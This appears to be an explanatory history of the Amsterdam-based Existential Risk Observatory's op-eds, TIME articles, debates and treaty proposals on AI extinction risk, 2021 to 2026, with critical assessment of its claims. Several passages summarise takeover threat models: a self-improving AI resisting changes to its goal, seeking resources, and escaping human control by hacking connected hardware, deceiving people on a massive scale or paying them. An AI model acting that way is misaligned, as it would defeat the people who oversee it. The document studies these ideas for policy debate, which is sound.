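# The Existential Risk Observatory's op-eds and media work on AI extinction risk

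## The founding of the organisation and its first Dutch op-eds, 2021 to 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory is a small nonprofit foundation in Amsterdam that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. Otto Barten founded it in May 2021. Its people write opinion articles for newspapers and magazines, organise debates, run surveys and advise policymakers. They began by working on all kinds of extinction risk but soon worked mostly on AI.

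The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk, or x-risk, as a risk of human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. People who worry about AI add it to the list because of where the technology is heading. Several companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any cognitive task at human level. Nobody has a dependable method of alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals people want it to. A very capable AI with other goals might resist correction. Loss of control is the point at which people can no longer stop it from pursuing those goals. People disagree about how likely this is and whether it would end in extinction.

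Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable energy engineer by training, had worked as a consultant and had founded and sold a start-up in smart charging for electric cars. He later wrote that he gave up his work on the energy transition to start the organisation because he thought raising awareness of existential risk from AI should be a major cause. The board had an entrepreneur as treasurer and a communication expert from a Dutch publishing house as secretary. The team consisted of a conference organiser, a content marketer and two researchers, one of them a mathematician who checked that the information was reliable and up to date. None of their published biographies mentions work in AI research, so the organisation had to look outside its own staff and board for scientific authority. It had no outside funding in 2021.

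### The theory of change

Otto Barten introduced the organisation on 12 August 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many readers there already took existential risk seriously, but they needed to hear why anyone should spend effort on telling everybody else about it.

The Existential Risk Observatory argued that most people had never encountered the idea of existential risk because researchers in the field understandably put their research first and explained it to a general audience second, or not at all. The organisation expected wider awareness to bring more talented people, more private and public funding, and more institutes to the problem. People who already knew of the risk in principle would give it a higher priority, and the small field would become more diverse, which should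 make its responses more robust. The organisation knew of no other group that concentrated on this kind of communication, so it also expected its own contribution to have more effect than it would in a crowded area.

The plan depended on articles making people aware of existential risk, and on those people then changing careers, giving money or pressing their governments. This was plausible, but in 2021 it was mostly conjecture. The organisation cited no case of a field that had grown this way and set no target for any of the five results. It did promise to study which methods of communication work, because it had found very little research on this.

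The list of five does not include regulation, and the 2021 version focused mainly on researchers and their funders. Regulation became very important later. In a funding appeal written on the day TIME published the organisation's fourth article, Barten called low public awareness a major reason why laws to reduce the risk fail to pass.

### Why newspapers

The organisation chose traditional media over social media for two reasons. A newspaper article leaves room for a careful message, whereas a social media post might attract no attention unless it is more sensational than its writers would like. A newspaper also lends its credibility to what it prints. For an unknown foundation with an alarming message, the second reason probably mattered as much as the first.

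In early 2022, a reader on the forum pointed out a further advantage of op-eds, which are opinion articles by people outside a newspaper's staff. Effective altruists had generally avoided the press for fear that journalists would misunderstand them, pick unflattering quotations or distort their words to fit a story, but the writer of an op-ed keeps control of the argument. The same reader worried that "existential risk" might become a buzzword attached to unrelated proposals, but doubted that a couple of articles could cause this. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that more than 90% of the few dozen mainstream articles it had seen on existential risk had none of the faults that people feared from journalists.

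The organisation used social media in a supporting role. Its sponsored campaigns reached about 300,000 people in the organisation's first year. They were intended partly to bring its print articles to more readers and partly to compare AI, climate, pandemics and the personal impact of a catastrophe as angles.

### The feared harms

The Existential Risk Observatory expected others in the field to object that talking to the public about extinction could cause panic, depression, passivity, politicisation and the crowding out of other important subjects. It replied that this had in effect already been tested, because several books, as well as articles in The Guardian, The Economist and The New Yorker, had presented existential risk to general readers. The organisation had looked at the responses on social media and had seen none of these effects "to any significant extent".

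This is thin evidence. The organisation did not report how many responses it had read, how it had chosen them or what it would have counted as panic. Most of the harms on the list would also be hard to see on social media. Someone who loses hope after reading an article may well post nothing, and it is in newsrooms and ministries that x-risk would push another subject off the agenda. Politicisation usually comes late, when a subject has become important enough for parties to fight over, so a calm reception for a few dozen articles is little evidence of how people would react to a successful campaign. The plan's small scale was a better defence. One or two Dutch op-eds, on top of what large English-language publications had already printed, were unlikely to upset the public mood, though this also limited how much good they could do.

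A separate worry is information hazards, meaning true information that can help someone cause harm, such as a published recipe for a dangerous virus. The organisation described three precautions against them. It had held long meetings with researchers and others at leading x-risk organisations and adjusted its plans in response to their comments. It had studied how leading institutes write for major publications and would follow their example in content and style. It would also leave out technical details and point instead to "a weakness in the system that should be fixed".

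The last rule suits pandemics, where the danger lies in the details, but it helps less with AI. One worry about AI is that the mere idea of an immensely powerful machine attracts people who want to build it first, and an article can spread that idea without technical details. The organisation would have to answer that the idea was already in circulation, which was true by 2021.

### How the first op-eds got into print

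By January 2022 the organisation had placed two op-eds. To look serious, it first set up things such as a website, a board and a legal structure. It then formed alliances with academics and hired a freelance PR person with journalistic experience, having advertised in August 2021 for a freelance press officer with a strong network in the Dutch public debate. It wrote the op-eds with the academics and the press officer, approached journalists interested in the topic, and submitted the texts, trying again where necessary.

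An online conference on 7 and 8 October 2021 was also meant to bring academics together with prominent figures in the public debate. Its speakers included academics from Harvard, the University of Groningen, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The head of a climate organisation and a campaigner against nuclear weapons also took part.

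The Existential Risk Observatory thought that people in other countries could copy its method without an academic background in AI or existential risk, if they had strong motivation and preferably some management experience. Its own founders lacked that academic background, though their academic allies provided some of the missing expertise.

One of the 2021 op-eds appeared in De Telegraaf, the largest newspaper in the Netherlands, and the other in Het Parool, a leading Amsterdam daily. In its report to the forum, the organisation linked to the Dutch texts and mentioned that one piece had an academic co-author "from a locally known university", but did not give the co-author's name or the op-eds' titles, dates or demands. It added that both pieces had left enough space for a relatively nuanced message.

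Two more Dutch op-eds followed in 2022, both in a "reputable, large newspaper" that the organisation's update did not name. Someone from the Future of Life Institute co-wrote one of them. According to the organisation's summary, the op-eds warned of existential risk, especially from AGI, and proposed easy first steps for the Dutch government, such as funding extra research on AI safety. This was a more modest proposal than the government-enforced halt to AI training that Barten argued for in TIME a year later. It also followed directly from the organisation's theory of change, since it would mean more funding and more researchers.

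### Seven articles plus two

The organisation aimed to increase the number of Dutch articles on existential risk by at least 25% by the end of March 2022, and on 14 January it announced that it had done so. It had counted seven articles on existential risk and AI in the national print media in 2021 that it had played no part in. Its own two op-eds brought the total to nine, an increase of 29%.

The calculation is correct, but it is based on very few articles. With only one op-ed, the rise would have been 14%, below the target. If the organisation overlooked two articles by others, the baseline was actually nine and the rise was 22%, which also misses the target. The organisation did not publish a list of the seven articles it counted, so outsiders cannot check the count.

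The measure had also changed. In August it was the number of articles in major news outlets that used the words "existential risk" in a relevant context. The January figure covered articles about existential risk and AI in national print media, which excludes online outlets and, if taken literally, articles on pandemics or nuclear war. A narrower category tends to have a smaller baseline, so two op-eds make a larger percentage.

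The organisation calculated the 29% by comparing the actual total for 2021 with what the total would have been without the two op-eds. The figure does not show a rise over time, because the organisation gave no total for 2020. The calculation assumes that no editor would have used the space for another article on the subject, which is reasonable for so rare a topic. But a yearly total of about seven can easily change by two or three through chance alone (for independent events the standard deviation is the square root of seven, about 2.6), so someone who looked only at the totals could not have told that a campaign was under way.

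The two articles show that a new foundation, with its own money and no reputation, could get its argument into two large newspapers within eight months. The Existential Risk Observatory went further and considered it proven that a small organisation "can influence a national debate", but showing that would require knowing what readers or politicians did next. The two newspapers claimed a combined readership of about 1.2 million, some 540,000 of them in print, but how many of these people read the op-eds is unknown. The organisation took its estimate of how many would change their minds from general research on op-eds.

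### The targets for 2022 and the first grant

For 2022 the organisation dropped the percentage and set three goals: at least three articles in leading Dutch media, at least three in leading American media, and outside funding. It had compared six countries on their need for more awareness of x-risk and on its own capacity to work there. The Netherlands scored relatively low on need and relatively high on capacity, and the organisation kept it on the list because it saw its best chance of concrete results there, such as more research. The United States and China both scored high on need, but the organisation rated its capacity in China as low. It knew the language and the media in the United States reasonably well, and hoped that work there would bring research funding and a worldwide readership.

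By the middle of 2022, the organisation had published two of the three Dutch op-eds it was aiming for. It probably published a third before January, since Otto Barten counted "about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers" about two years after the founding. The organisation appears to have missed its American goal for 2022 entirely, because the only American publication in Barten's tally is TIME. *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, by Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, appeared there in early 2023.

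The Existential Risk Observatory was more pleased with results it had not set as targets. A leading columnist had written about AI x-risk in a leading newspaper, and another journalist was planning a major article and had proposed a public debate. The organisation concluded that op-eds could realistically lead to wider coverage. It also came to think that most of the informing happens through personal contact, and that the real work is to convince leading figures in the public debate, who then inform others. It had held a drinks evening where journalists could meet effective altruists and other thinkers, and judged that this had worked very well. It did not say whether the columnist had read its op-eds or come to its events, so any link between its work and that column is a guess.

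The organisation did meet its funding goal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed a $44,000 grant to it for general support in the first half of the year, funded by Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Five advisers estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant and revised their estimates in discussion. Tallinn decided how far to rely on each adviser and could adjust the final amounts. The grant was among the smaller ones in the round, in which Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, received $1,274,000.

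Barten's organisation took the grant as proof that the x-risk community backed its approach, but the fund's explanation of its procedure supports a weaker conclusion. The procedure favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that the resulting list does not especially represent the group's average opinion. No adviser publicly objected to this grant, though at least one objected to another grant in the round. The money made the organisation less dependent on its founders, who until then had supplied most of the work and funding, but did not make it secure. In the later appeal, after two other funders had also contributed, Barten described all the support so far as "relatively modest amounts" and said the remaining reserves would last about five months.

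## The international op-eds and their case for a pause and a treaty, 2023 to 2026

The American magazine TIME published four articles by Otto Barten between February 2023 and November 2024, two of them with a co-author. TIME's *Otto Barten* page lists none after that. All four warn that people could lose control of AI and die out as a result. In February 2023 Barten wanted more research. By July he wanted governments to immediately stop the training of more capable models. In May 2024 he called for a halt only when AI came close to being able to take over, and in November he proposed a treaty that would commit states to such a halt.

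### The extinction argument

Barten and Yampolskiy published their article on 27 February 2023, within weeks of the first reports that Microsoft's Bing Chat was producing threats and declarations of love. Their argument, which does not depend on such chatbots, starts from the definition of AGI. Because AI research is a cognitive task, an AGI could do it and so improve AI. Each better AI could then build a better one, in a loop with no known theoretical limit.

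An AGI could by definition do AI research, but it doesn't follow that the self-improvement loop would run far past human ability. On that point, they observed only that nobody knows of a limit. Barten himself later raised an objection on the discussion site LessWrong, writing as otto.barten. He noted that self-improvement works only on algorithms, so the supply of computing power and data might stop it well short of superintelligence, an AI that far outsmarts people.

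The next premise is that a self-improving AI would resist changes to its goal, because a new goal would make it less likely to achieve its current one. Barten and Yampolskiy added instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek more resources and more ability, because both help with almost any goal. This reasoning is sound for a system that plans ahead to achieve one fixed goal, but they assumed, without arguing for it, that AI companies will build such a system.

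To show how a harmless goal could turn deadly, they imagined an AI tasked with making a universal vaccine against a virus like COVID-19. Because the virus mutates in humans, fewer humans would mean fewer mutations, so the AI might design a vaccine that lowers fertility or raises mortality. The example illustrates the worry well, but it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

They supported the claim that alignment is unsolved with other people's research, which finds a trade-off between an AI's capability and its controllability, and with cases in which models in use had not behaved as their developers intended. They also argued that nobody has settled whose values an aligned AI should follow. Their examples were Facebook's algorithms, which others had linked to violence against the Rohingya, and Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. These examples are reasons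 to distrust technology companies with the choice, but not evidence that nobody could make it well.

Barten and Yampolskiy also cited an AI Impacts survey in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. AI Impacts ran a larger survey in late 2023. Between 38% and 51% of its 2,778 respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The worry thus stayed common in the profession, but the respondents were guessing about a technology that did not exist yet, and their answers do not test any of the premises.

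The demands were mild for an argument of this kind. They were that AI companies employ more people on misalignment than the roughly 100 then working on it, that experts urgently study how to make the technology safe or regulate it internationally, and that everyone else read up on the subject.

### A pause at the level of GPT-4

The tone had changed five months later, when TIME published *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction* on 20 July 2023. Barten wrote it with Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a pause. In the meantime, hundreds of scientists and industry leaders had signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

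The two wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Regulators would base the limit on the amount of computation a training run needs and adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and Britain, where the leading labs were, could act at once, and other countries could join through a treaty at Britain's planned autumn AI summit. Labs could train more capable models only after they had decisively solved the technical problem of alignment and dealt with several other problems, including how to combine humanity's conflicting values.

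*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July 2026, explains that a cap on computing power alone does not halt progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under it. Lowering the cap to correct for these gains works only if regulators can measure them in time.

Barten and Meindertsma also argued that a superintelligence could cause human extinction without wanting people dead. They wrote that humans routinely wipe out other species as a side effect of growing food and expanding their economies, and that an AI that pushed its goal to the limit might do the same to humans. They compared fighting back to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where one can predict losing without being able to predict his moves.

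A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the chess comparison was bad. They argued that the smarter side can lose if it starts from a worse position, and said they could easily beat the chess program Stockfish if it had to play without its queen. They added that Carlsen's strength is known from earlier games, but there have been no earlier wars between humans and AI to judge by. Another reader answered that an AI would have the advantage in knowledge and speed.

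The objection is a good one, since humans would start out in control of the factories and armies. Barten and Meindertsma suggested that an AI could get around this by hacking connected hardware, deceiving people on a massive scale, or paying them to do what it needs. The claim that these methods would be enough is the weakest part of their argument, and they supported it with scenarios but no evidence. In his later notes on LessWrong, Barten listed the counterargument that intelligence needs society's help to become powerful, and that society would help only an AI that shares its aims.

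Others objected to the pause itself. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the same forum, argues that alignment and capabilities work are almost inseparable, so pausing capabilities research might also set back alignment research. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and alignment work was mostly theory and philosophical argument. This history is a reason not to forbid stronger models until someone solves alignment, but it is a weaker objection to a pause at GPT-4, because researchers would still have had GPT-4 to study.

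Britain held its summit in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration of concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, but they did not agree to a pause.

### A later pause

*How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late* appeared on 16 May 2024, the week OpenAI released GPT-4o. Barten had earlier drawn the line at GPT-4, but he now wrote that governments would have to make labs stop when capabilities reached "near-takeover levels" if there was still no satisfactory plan for alignment. He did not explain the change, though in his next TIME article he remarked that many people found an early pause politically unpalatable.

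He was optimistic about enforcement, at least for the near future. Only a few large companies could afford the biggest training runs, so a pause depended mostly on political will. Later, as hardware and algorithms improved, enforcing a pause would require a treaty between countries and strict hardware controls within them. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that is probably Barten's contribution of January 2023, similarly warns that once small teams can train powerful models, regulating hardware may be the only option left.

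Meanwhile, Barten wanted governments to license AI developers, test models, track AI hardware and make labs liable for more of the harm they cause. He also wanted an international AI agency and a scientific panel on AI risks like the one on climate change. His list included keeping copyrighted material out of training data, which has little to do with extinction.

Barten admitted that a pause would delay cures for diseases and a great deal of economic growth. When Fleming (2024) pressed him on this in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?*, an interview for the Australian Journal of Work and Ideas, he replied that people who worry about lost benefits "are right, but avoiding human extinction is more important". This is persuasive to someone who already thinks the risk is considerable. But the patients who would die waiting for a cure matter more to someone who puts the risk at one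 in a million, and Barten's reply gives that person no reason to change the estimate.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

On 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump's election victory, TIME published Barten's *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended "if-then commitments", which are promises that take effect if developers find certain dangerous capabilities in their systems. Barten proposed turning these commitments into a treaty between states.

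The signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Public AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. The AI of 2024 could stay in use, as could future systems for single tasks such as climate modelling. A lab could develop more general AI if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002%, which Barten gave as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

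By this time he had also changed his reasons for regulation. In 2023 the case for a pause was that alignment was unsolved. Now he argued that even solving it would not be enough, because one friendly AI does not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. He explained in a discussion under the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* that in a world with many AGIs, someone will sooner or later build a hostile one, by malice or by mistake, so aligned AI keeps people safe only if defence is easier than attack. He allowed for exceptions, such as a first AGI so far ahead that it could block all others. This argument gives people a reason to support the treaty even if they are confident about alignment.

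Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the proposal in a March preprint, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The first step is to set a threshold for the computation used in training, which regulators count in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Earlier proposals for international agreements had put such thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues chose no number and left the institutes to set and revise one.

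The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could inspect the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to know their customers and report how much computation each one used. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure development stopped. Unlike several other proposals, this one would not exempt an international laboratory.

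The TIME article described a halt to all potentially unsafe training in a country, while the preprint describes a halt to only the model that fails. The preprint also covers malicious use and other malfunctions, not just loss of control, so a model that would help terrorists make a weapon could trigger a pause.

The treaty would require developers to convince the institutes that a model is not unacceptably dangerous, but it would require states to stop the model's development only if the institutes determine that it is. Tests will often support neither conclusion, so the treaty would need a rule for those cases. For a risk of extinction, the cautious rule is to stop development.

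The comparison with reactors is weaker than it looks. Barten put the figure at 0.002% a year in TIME but had told Fleming 0.0001% a few weeks earlier, and the preprint cites an American regulatory goal of 0.01% for damage to a reactor core, a hundred times the lowest figure. The risk people accept from a reactor is also a poor guide to the risk of human extinction they should accept. If loss of control meant extinction, a risk of 0.002% a year would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year from a single model. Engineers can also estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data about AI. In practice, no lab could prove that the risk was so small, so this exception would amount to a ban. Barten partly conceded this when he told Fleming he was not sure that people would ever be able to build AI beyond that level responsibly.

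The treaty would not protect jobs. Barten told Fleming that AI below the permitted limit might still do better than most white-collar workers, and that voters could then choose to reserve some work for humans.

### Who would order the halt

When Barten posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called the headline clickbait because it promised a solution while the text left the crucial details for safety institutes to work out. Barten replied that TIME had chosen the title, which he changed on the forum. He said the article only outlined a solution and that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause.

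The reader had identified the main difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute has itself said tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Barten expected that nobody would know exactly where loss of control begins, and wanted a large safety margin below it. He thought the relevant abilities included manipulation, hacking, long-term planning and self-improvement, and said that surprisingly little research connected capability levels to particular threats. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) presented an attempt to fill this gap, a website by his organisation and PauseAI that tracks test scores for nine dangerous capabilities. The site makes progress easier to see, but states would still have to agree on the score at which to stop.

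Barten's own argument for urgency is also a reason to doubt a treaty that waits for warning signs. The AI scientist Yann LeCun had compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Barten answered that technology can advance suddenly, and that after another breakthrough AGI might be only a few months of training away. That is a good reason to have a treaty ready, but a sudden advance might also carry a model through the whole safety margin between two tests.

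The institutes that the treaty relies on as judges have also changed. The United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. *The Law of Stop*, a legal study from September 2026, describes how the centre kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and extended them to Microsoft, Google and xAI. But the American executive order on advanced AI does not specify who may order a deployment to stop, and it does not authorise compulsory approval before release. OpenAI did delay one model at the government's request, under protest. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Barten listed China in TIME among the countries with an institute, but according to the preprint it had no official one, only five organisations that together did similar work. In the two countries that matter most, then, the American institute lacks the power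 to stop a deployment, and the Chinese one did not exist as a single body when Barten proposed the treaty.

### Cheating

The hosts of the podcast London Futurists devoted a 2025 episode with Barten to the further question of how a treaty can hold when the parties are strongly tempted to break it and cheating may be hard to detect. In TIME he had written that the signatories would have an interest in checking on each other. They surely would, but that doesn't mean they would be able to.

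Some earlier arms treaties set discouraging precedents. R Street, an American think tank that opposes signing an agreement, recalls in *AI Dialogue with China* that Japan left the Washington naval treaties in 1934 and built warships freely, while the other countries had planned their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union began a huge secret biological weapons programme right after it signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. AI training is easier to detect than biological weapons work, at least while it requires enormous data centres. Scholefield and colleagues rank ways of checking compliance by feasibility, with customs and financial records first, then satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices in the chips themselves. The methods that are ready now can find chips and buildings, but they reveal little about what the computers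 are training.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping anyone from acquiring computing power outside the control system, finding any that is already hidden, and preventing escape from the system. These tasks get harder as dangerous capabilities come to require less computation, because more people can then break the rules. In a summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they suggest that for every policy there may be a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. Barten was more optimistic in TIME two years earlier, when he thought political will was most of the problem.

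Waiting to pause also makes cheating easier. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper from November 2026, shows that computing power keeps growing even during a pause that everyone respects, so a secret advance takes less and less time. If a treaty takes effect only near the danger point, its pause begins when computing power is already plentiful and a cheater has little further to go. The pause at GPT-4 would have left more room for error.

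Barten accepted the condition more for political reasons than technical ones. He commented on LessWrong that the organisation would happily sign up for an unconditional pause, but that he saw no interest in a pause, conditional or not.

### The appeal to Trump and Xi

In May 2025, after the United States and China had agreed to cut tariffs, the organisation published an article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The organisation called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to sign the conditional treaty and to bring China into the international network of safety institutes. Barten reposted the article on 16 May under the title *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*.

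One argument in the op-ed does not depend on extinction. Even if people keep control of AGI, the United States and China may sabotage each other's projects for fear of being dominated, and this could escalate into war. A treaty would reassure both countries. It would also benefit China by replacing unilateral US chip restrictions with joint control of computing power.

The prediction that the rest of the world would follow is less convincing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing national rules provide little basis for an international agreement on which kinds of AI to ban, and that prohibitions are rarest where the risks are most serious.

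A year later, in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, as *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports. No evidence connects this to the op-ed, and a dialogue is far from a treaty. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to exchange technical practices and avoid anything like arms control.

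The op-ed seems to have been the last of its kind for some time. Barten, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Otto, shared research and survey results there between then and January 2026, but no further newspaper articles. The American online magazine Salon also lists him as a writer on its *Otto Barten* page.

By late 2026 the heads of AI companies were also proposing conditional limits. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested outside evaluators inside the labs and shared checkpoints for capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. In November, The Next Web reported, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Like Barten's treaty, this would let development continue until it reached an agreed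 limit, but the agreement would be between companies, while the treaty would bind states and let public institutes order a halt. The similarity does not suggest that the company heads took the idea from Barten, who had taken it from Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues.

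## AI extinction risk in the Dutch press, 2023 to 2026

Dutch media discussed the danger of an AI takeover long before ChatGPT. On the television programme Buitenhof on 7 December 2014, the philosopher Jos de Mul responded to Stephen Hawking's warnings about it. According to *Dutch National TV* (2014), a blog post by the Utrecht University research project REINS, he thought people do not need a picture of doomsday to worry about their growing dependence on AI. Dutch critics of the extinction argument were still making much the same point in 2023.

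The subject was rare in 2021, when the Existential Risk Observatory counted seven articles in the national print media apart from its own two. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the daily NRC printed articles on AI on 3 June, 24 June, 8 July and 26 August 2023, and Het Parool printed them on 27 May and 23 September. Bio Based Press' *The ‘danger’ of AI* (2025) lists these six as part of a debate about whether AI threatens humanity, and concludes that people did not see computers as such a threat ten years earlier. Hawking's warning shows that some did, so the change was probably more in how seriously others took them. Six articles in four months is close to the organisation's total for all of 2021, but the comparison is loose because an article on AI may not mention extinction.

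Some of the new coverage came from people outside the organisation. The Future of Life Institute used an open letter in March 2023 to demand a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That same week, a Dutch newspaper printed a supporting op-ed by Van der Meulen, whose byline described her as an expert on cybersecurity and emerging technologies. In *Verstandig, een rem op de ontwikkeling van AI* ("Sensible, a brake on the development of AI"), she warned that AI could escape human control and called this an existential danger. Barten argued for a pause in TIME later that year, in July.

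The philosopher Bakker wrote in *Het monster van AI blijkt vooral de weerspiegeling van menselijk gebrek*, on the opinion site of the weekly EW, that doom-thinking had become dangerously fashionable and that nobody should frighten people needlessly about things they do not understand. He still expected resistance to AI to grow, because he thought more than enough was at stake even without Terminators.

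Public television also mentioned extinction risk, in an item of about two and a half minutes. A Dutch viewer reported it on LessWrong in *AI X-risk mentioned on Dutch public TV*, and guessed that about 70% of the Facebook reactions were incoherent and that the rest mixed worry with scepticism. A commenter warned against treating single items as data on public opinion and asked for a proper analysis of the most popular pieces. Likewise, individual newspaper articles show that editors were willing to print the subject, but measuring how much more often they did so would require a systematic count.

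### The motion for AI safety research

Parliament took up AI safety at about the same time. On 28 March 2023 the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, held a short debate on the government's own use of algorithms. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the social-liberal party D66, spent most of her two minutes on TikTok and on access to government data. According to the official record, Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), she said she had seventeen seconds left for a second motion and read it out without giving further reasons.

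In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the government to consider how it could encourage new scientific research on AI safety, for example through NWO, the national research funder. The motion did not mention extinction or loss of control. She used the English term "AI alignment" to mean keeping AI applications in line with society's norms and values, a definition that also covers problems such as a biased welfare algorithm. The state secretary left the decision to the chamber, and MPs adopted the motion unanimously on 4 April (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2023). The motion was easy to support because it set no budget or deadline.

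Barten later listed the motion among the results of his organisation's work. Some circumstantial evidence supports this claim. The organisation's 2022 op-eds had also asked the Dutch government for extra research on AI safety, and its field used the terms "AI safety" and "alignment". The organisation also reported that it had met several MPs and parliamentary assistants before its first public debate that spring, but it did not name them or say whether the meetings came before the motion.

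Dekker-Abdulaziz herself pointed to a different source, an earlier warning by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government. She knew the WRR's work on AI well, having chaired a committee debate on 25 January about the government's response to the council's AI report, according to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). She also had ChatGPT in mind. In another debate on the evening of 28 March, she asked for a government vision on generative AI and cited fraud in education, changes in the labour market and a race between the big technology companies, according to Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023).

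The open letter is a less likely cause. Van der Meulen dated its signing to the Wednesday, the day after Dekker-Abdulaziz filed her motion. Leijten submitted the first parliamentary questions about it on 30 March (*Vragen van het lid Leijten*, 2023). The letter may have made MPs more receptive by the time they voted. The organisation may well have supplied the idea or the vocabulary, but the documents do not show that it did.

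### The debates at Pakhuis de Zwijger

After the vote, the organisation held a public debate on AI extinction risk at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debate centre in Amsterdam. Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor at Berkeley, gave the main talk by video link. Pakhuis de Zwijger's *Existential risks of artificial intelligence* lists two MPs on the panel, Queeny Rajkowski of the governing party VVD and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The other panellists were Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an AI consultant from the Interior Ministry and a doctoral student in AI.

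The Existential Risk Observatory wanted the experts to influence the MPs, and it explained its method in *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk awareness*. The event cost less than €2,000, mostly for the venue, and took roughly four weeks of full-time work for two senior team members. All 320 free seats were taken. The organisers invited no sceptic because they thought one might reduce their chance of success and because people could hear the opposing view elsewhere. Several visitors said afterwards they would have preferred more of a debate.

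Both MPs proposed a follow-up meeting, the best sign that the evening had some effect. The organisers did not expect either MP to introduce policy soon, since the subject was "just one of fifty issues" for them. One journalist remarked that AI existential risk "is now suddenly a thing", and another interviewed Russell for what the organisation expected to be an article in a leading newspaper. The enthusiastic comments the organisation quoted came from WhatsApp groups of effective altruists, where it had also advertised the event, so they don't show what sceptical visitors thought.

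Dekker-Abdulaziz joined Brakel and Meindertsma on the panel at a second evening. In its announcement, Pakhuis de Zwijger called her motion recent. Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, gave the opening talk. The organisation also hosted a talk by Meindertsma, and Pakhuis de Zwijger's *PauseAI’s Joep Meindertsma* mentions that NRC had written about him and other activists the month before. By then the activists were getting news coverage and no longer depended on op-eds to reach readers.

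Writing as Otto, Barten counted about ten articles in Dutch newspapers. He listed them with the sold-out first debate, the motion and a single article in TIME, so he was writing after 4 April 2023 and probably before 20 July, when his second TIME article appeared. The organisation had reported four op-eds by mid-2022. If the count covers only op-eds, the other six must have appeared within about a year, a much faster pace than before. The release of ChatGPT could explain that, but Barten may also have been counting articles by journalists, since he described the ten only as a result of the organisation's work. The public record of its Dutch work from 2023 on is much fuller for events than for op-eds, and Barten is the main source for the figure of ten.

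### The petition of June 2023

On 13 June 2023 campaigners presented parliament with a petition titled "Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI"). Kees Verhoeven, a former D66 MP, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the VVD, explained it in the newspaper de Volkskrant. Nearly 600 well-known Dutch people had already signed. According to Security Management's *Petitie Nederland moet voortouw nemen in EU bij regulering AI*, the petitioners wanted European rules for AI before the end of the year, with the Netherlands taking the lead. They argued that if policymakers had known in the early years of the internet what they know now, they would have done far more.

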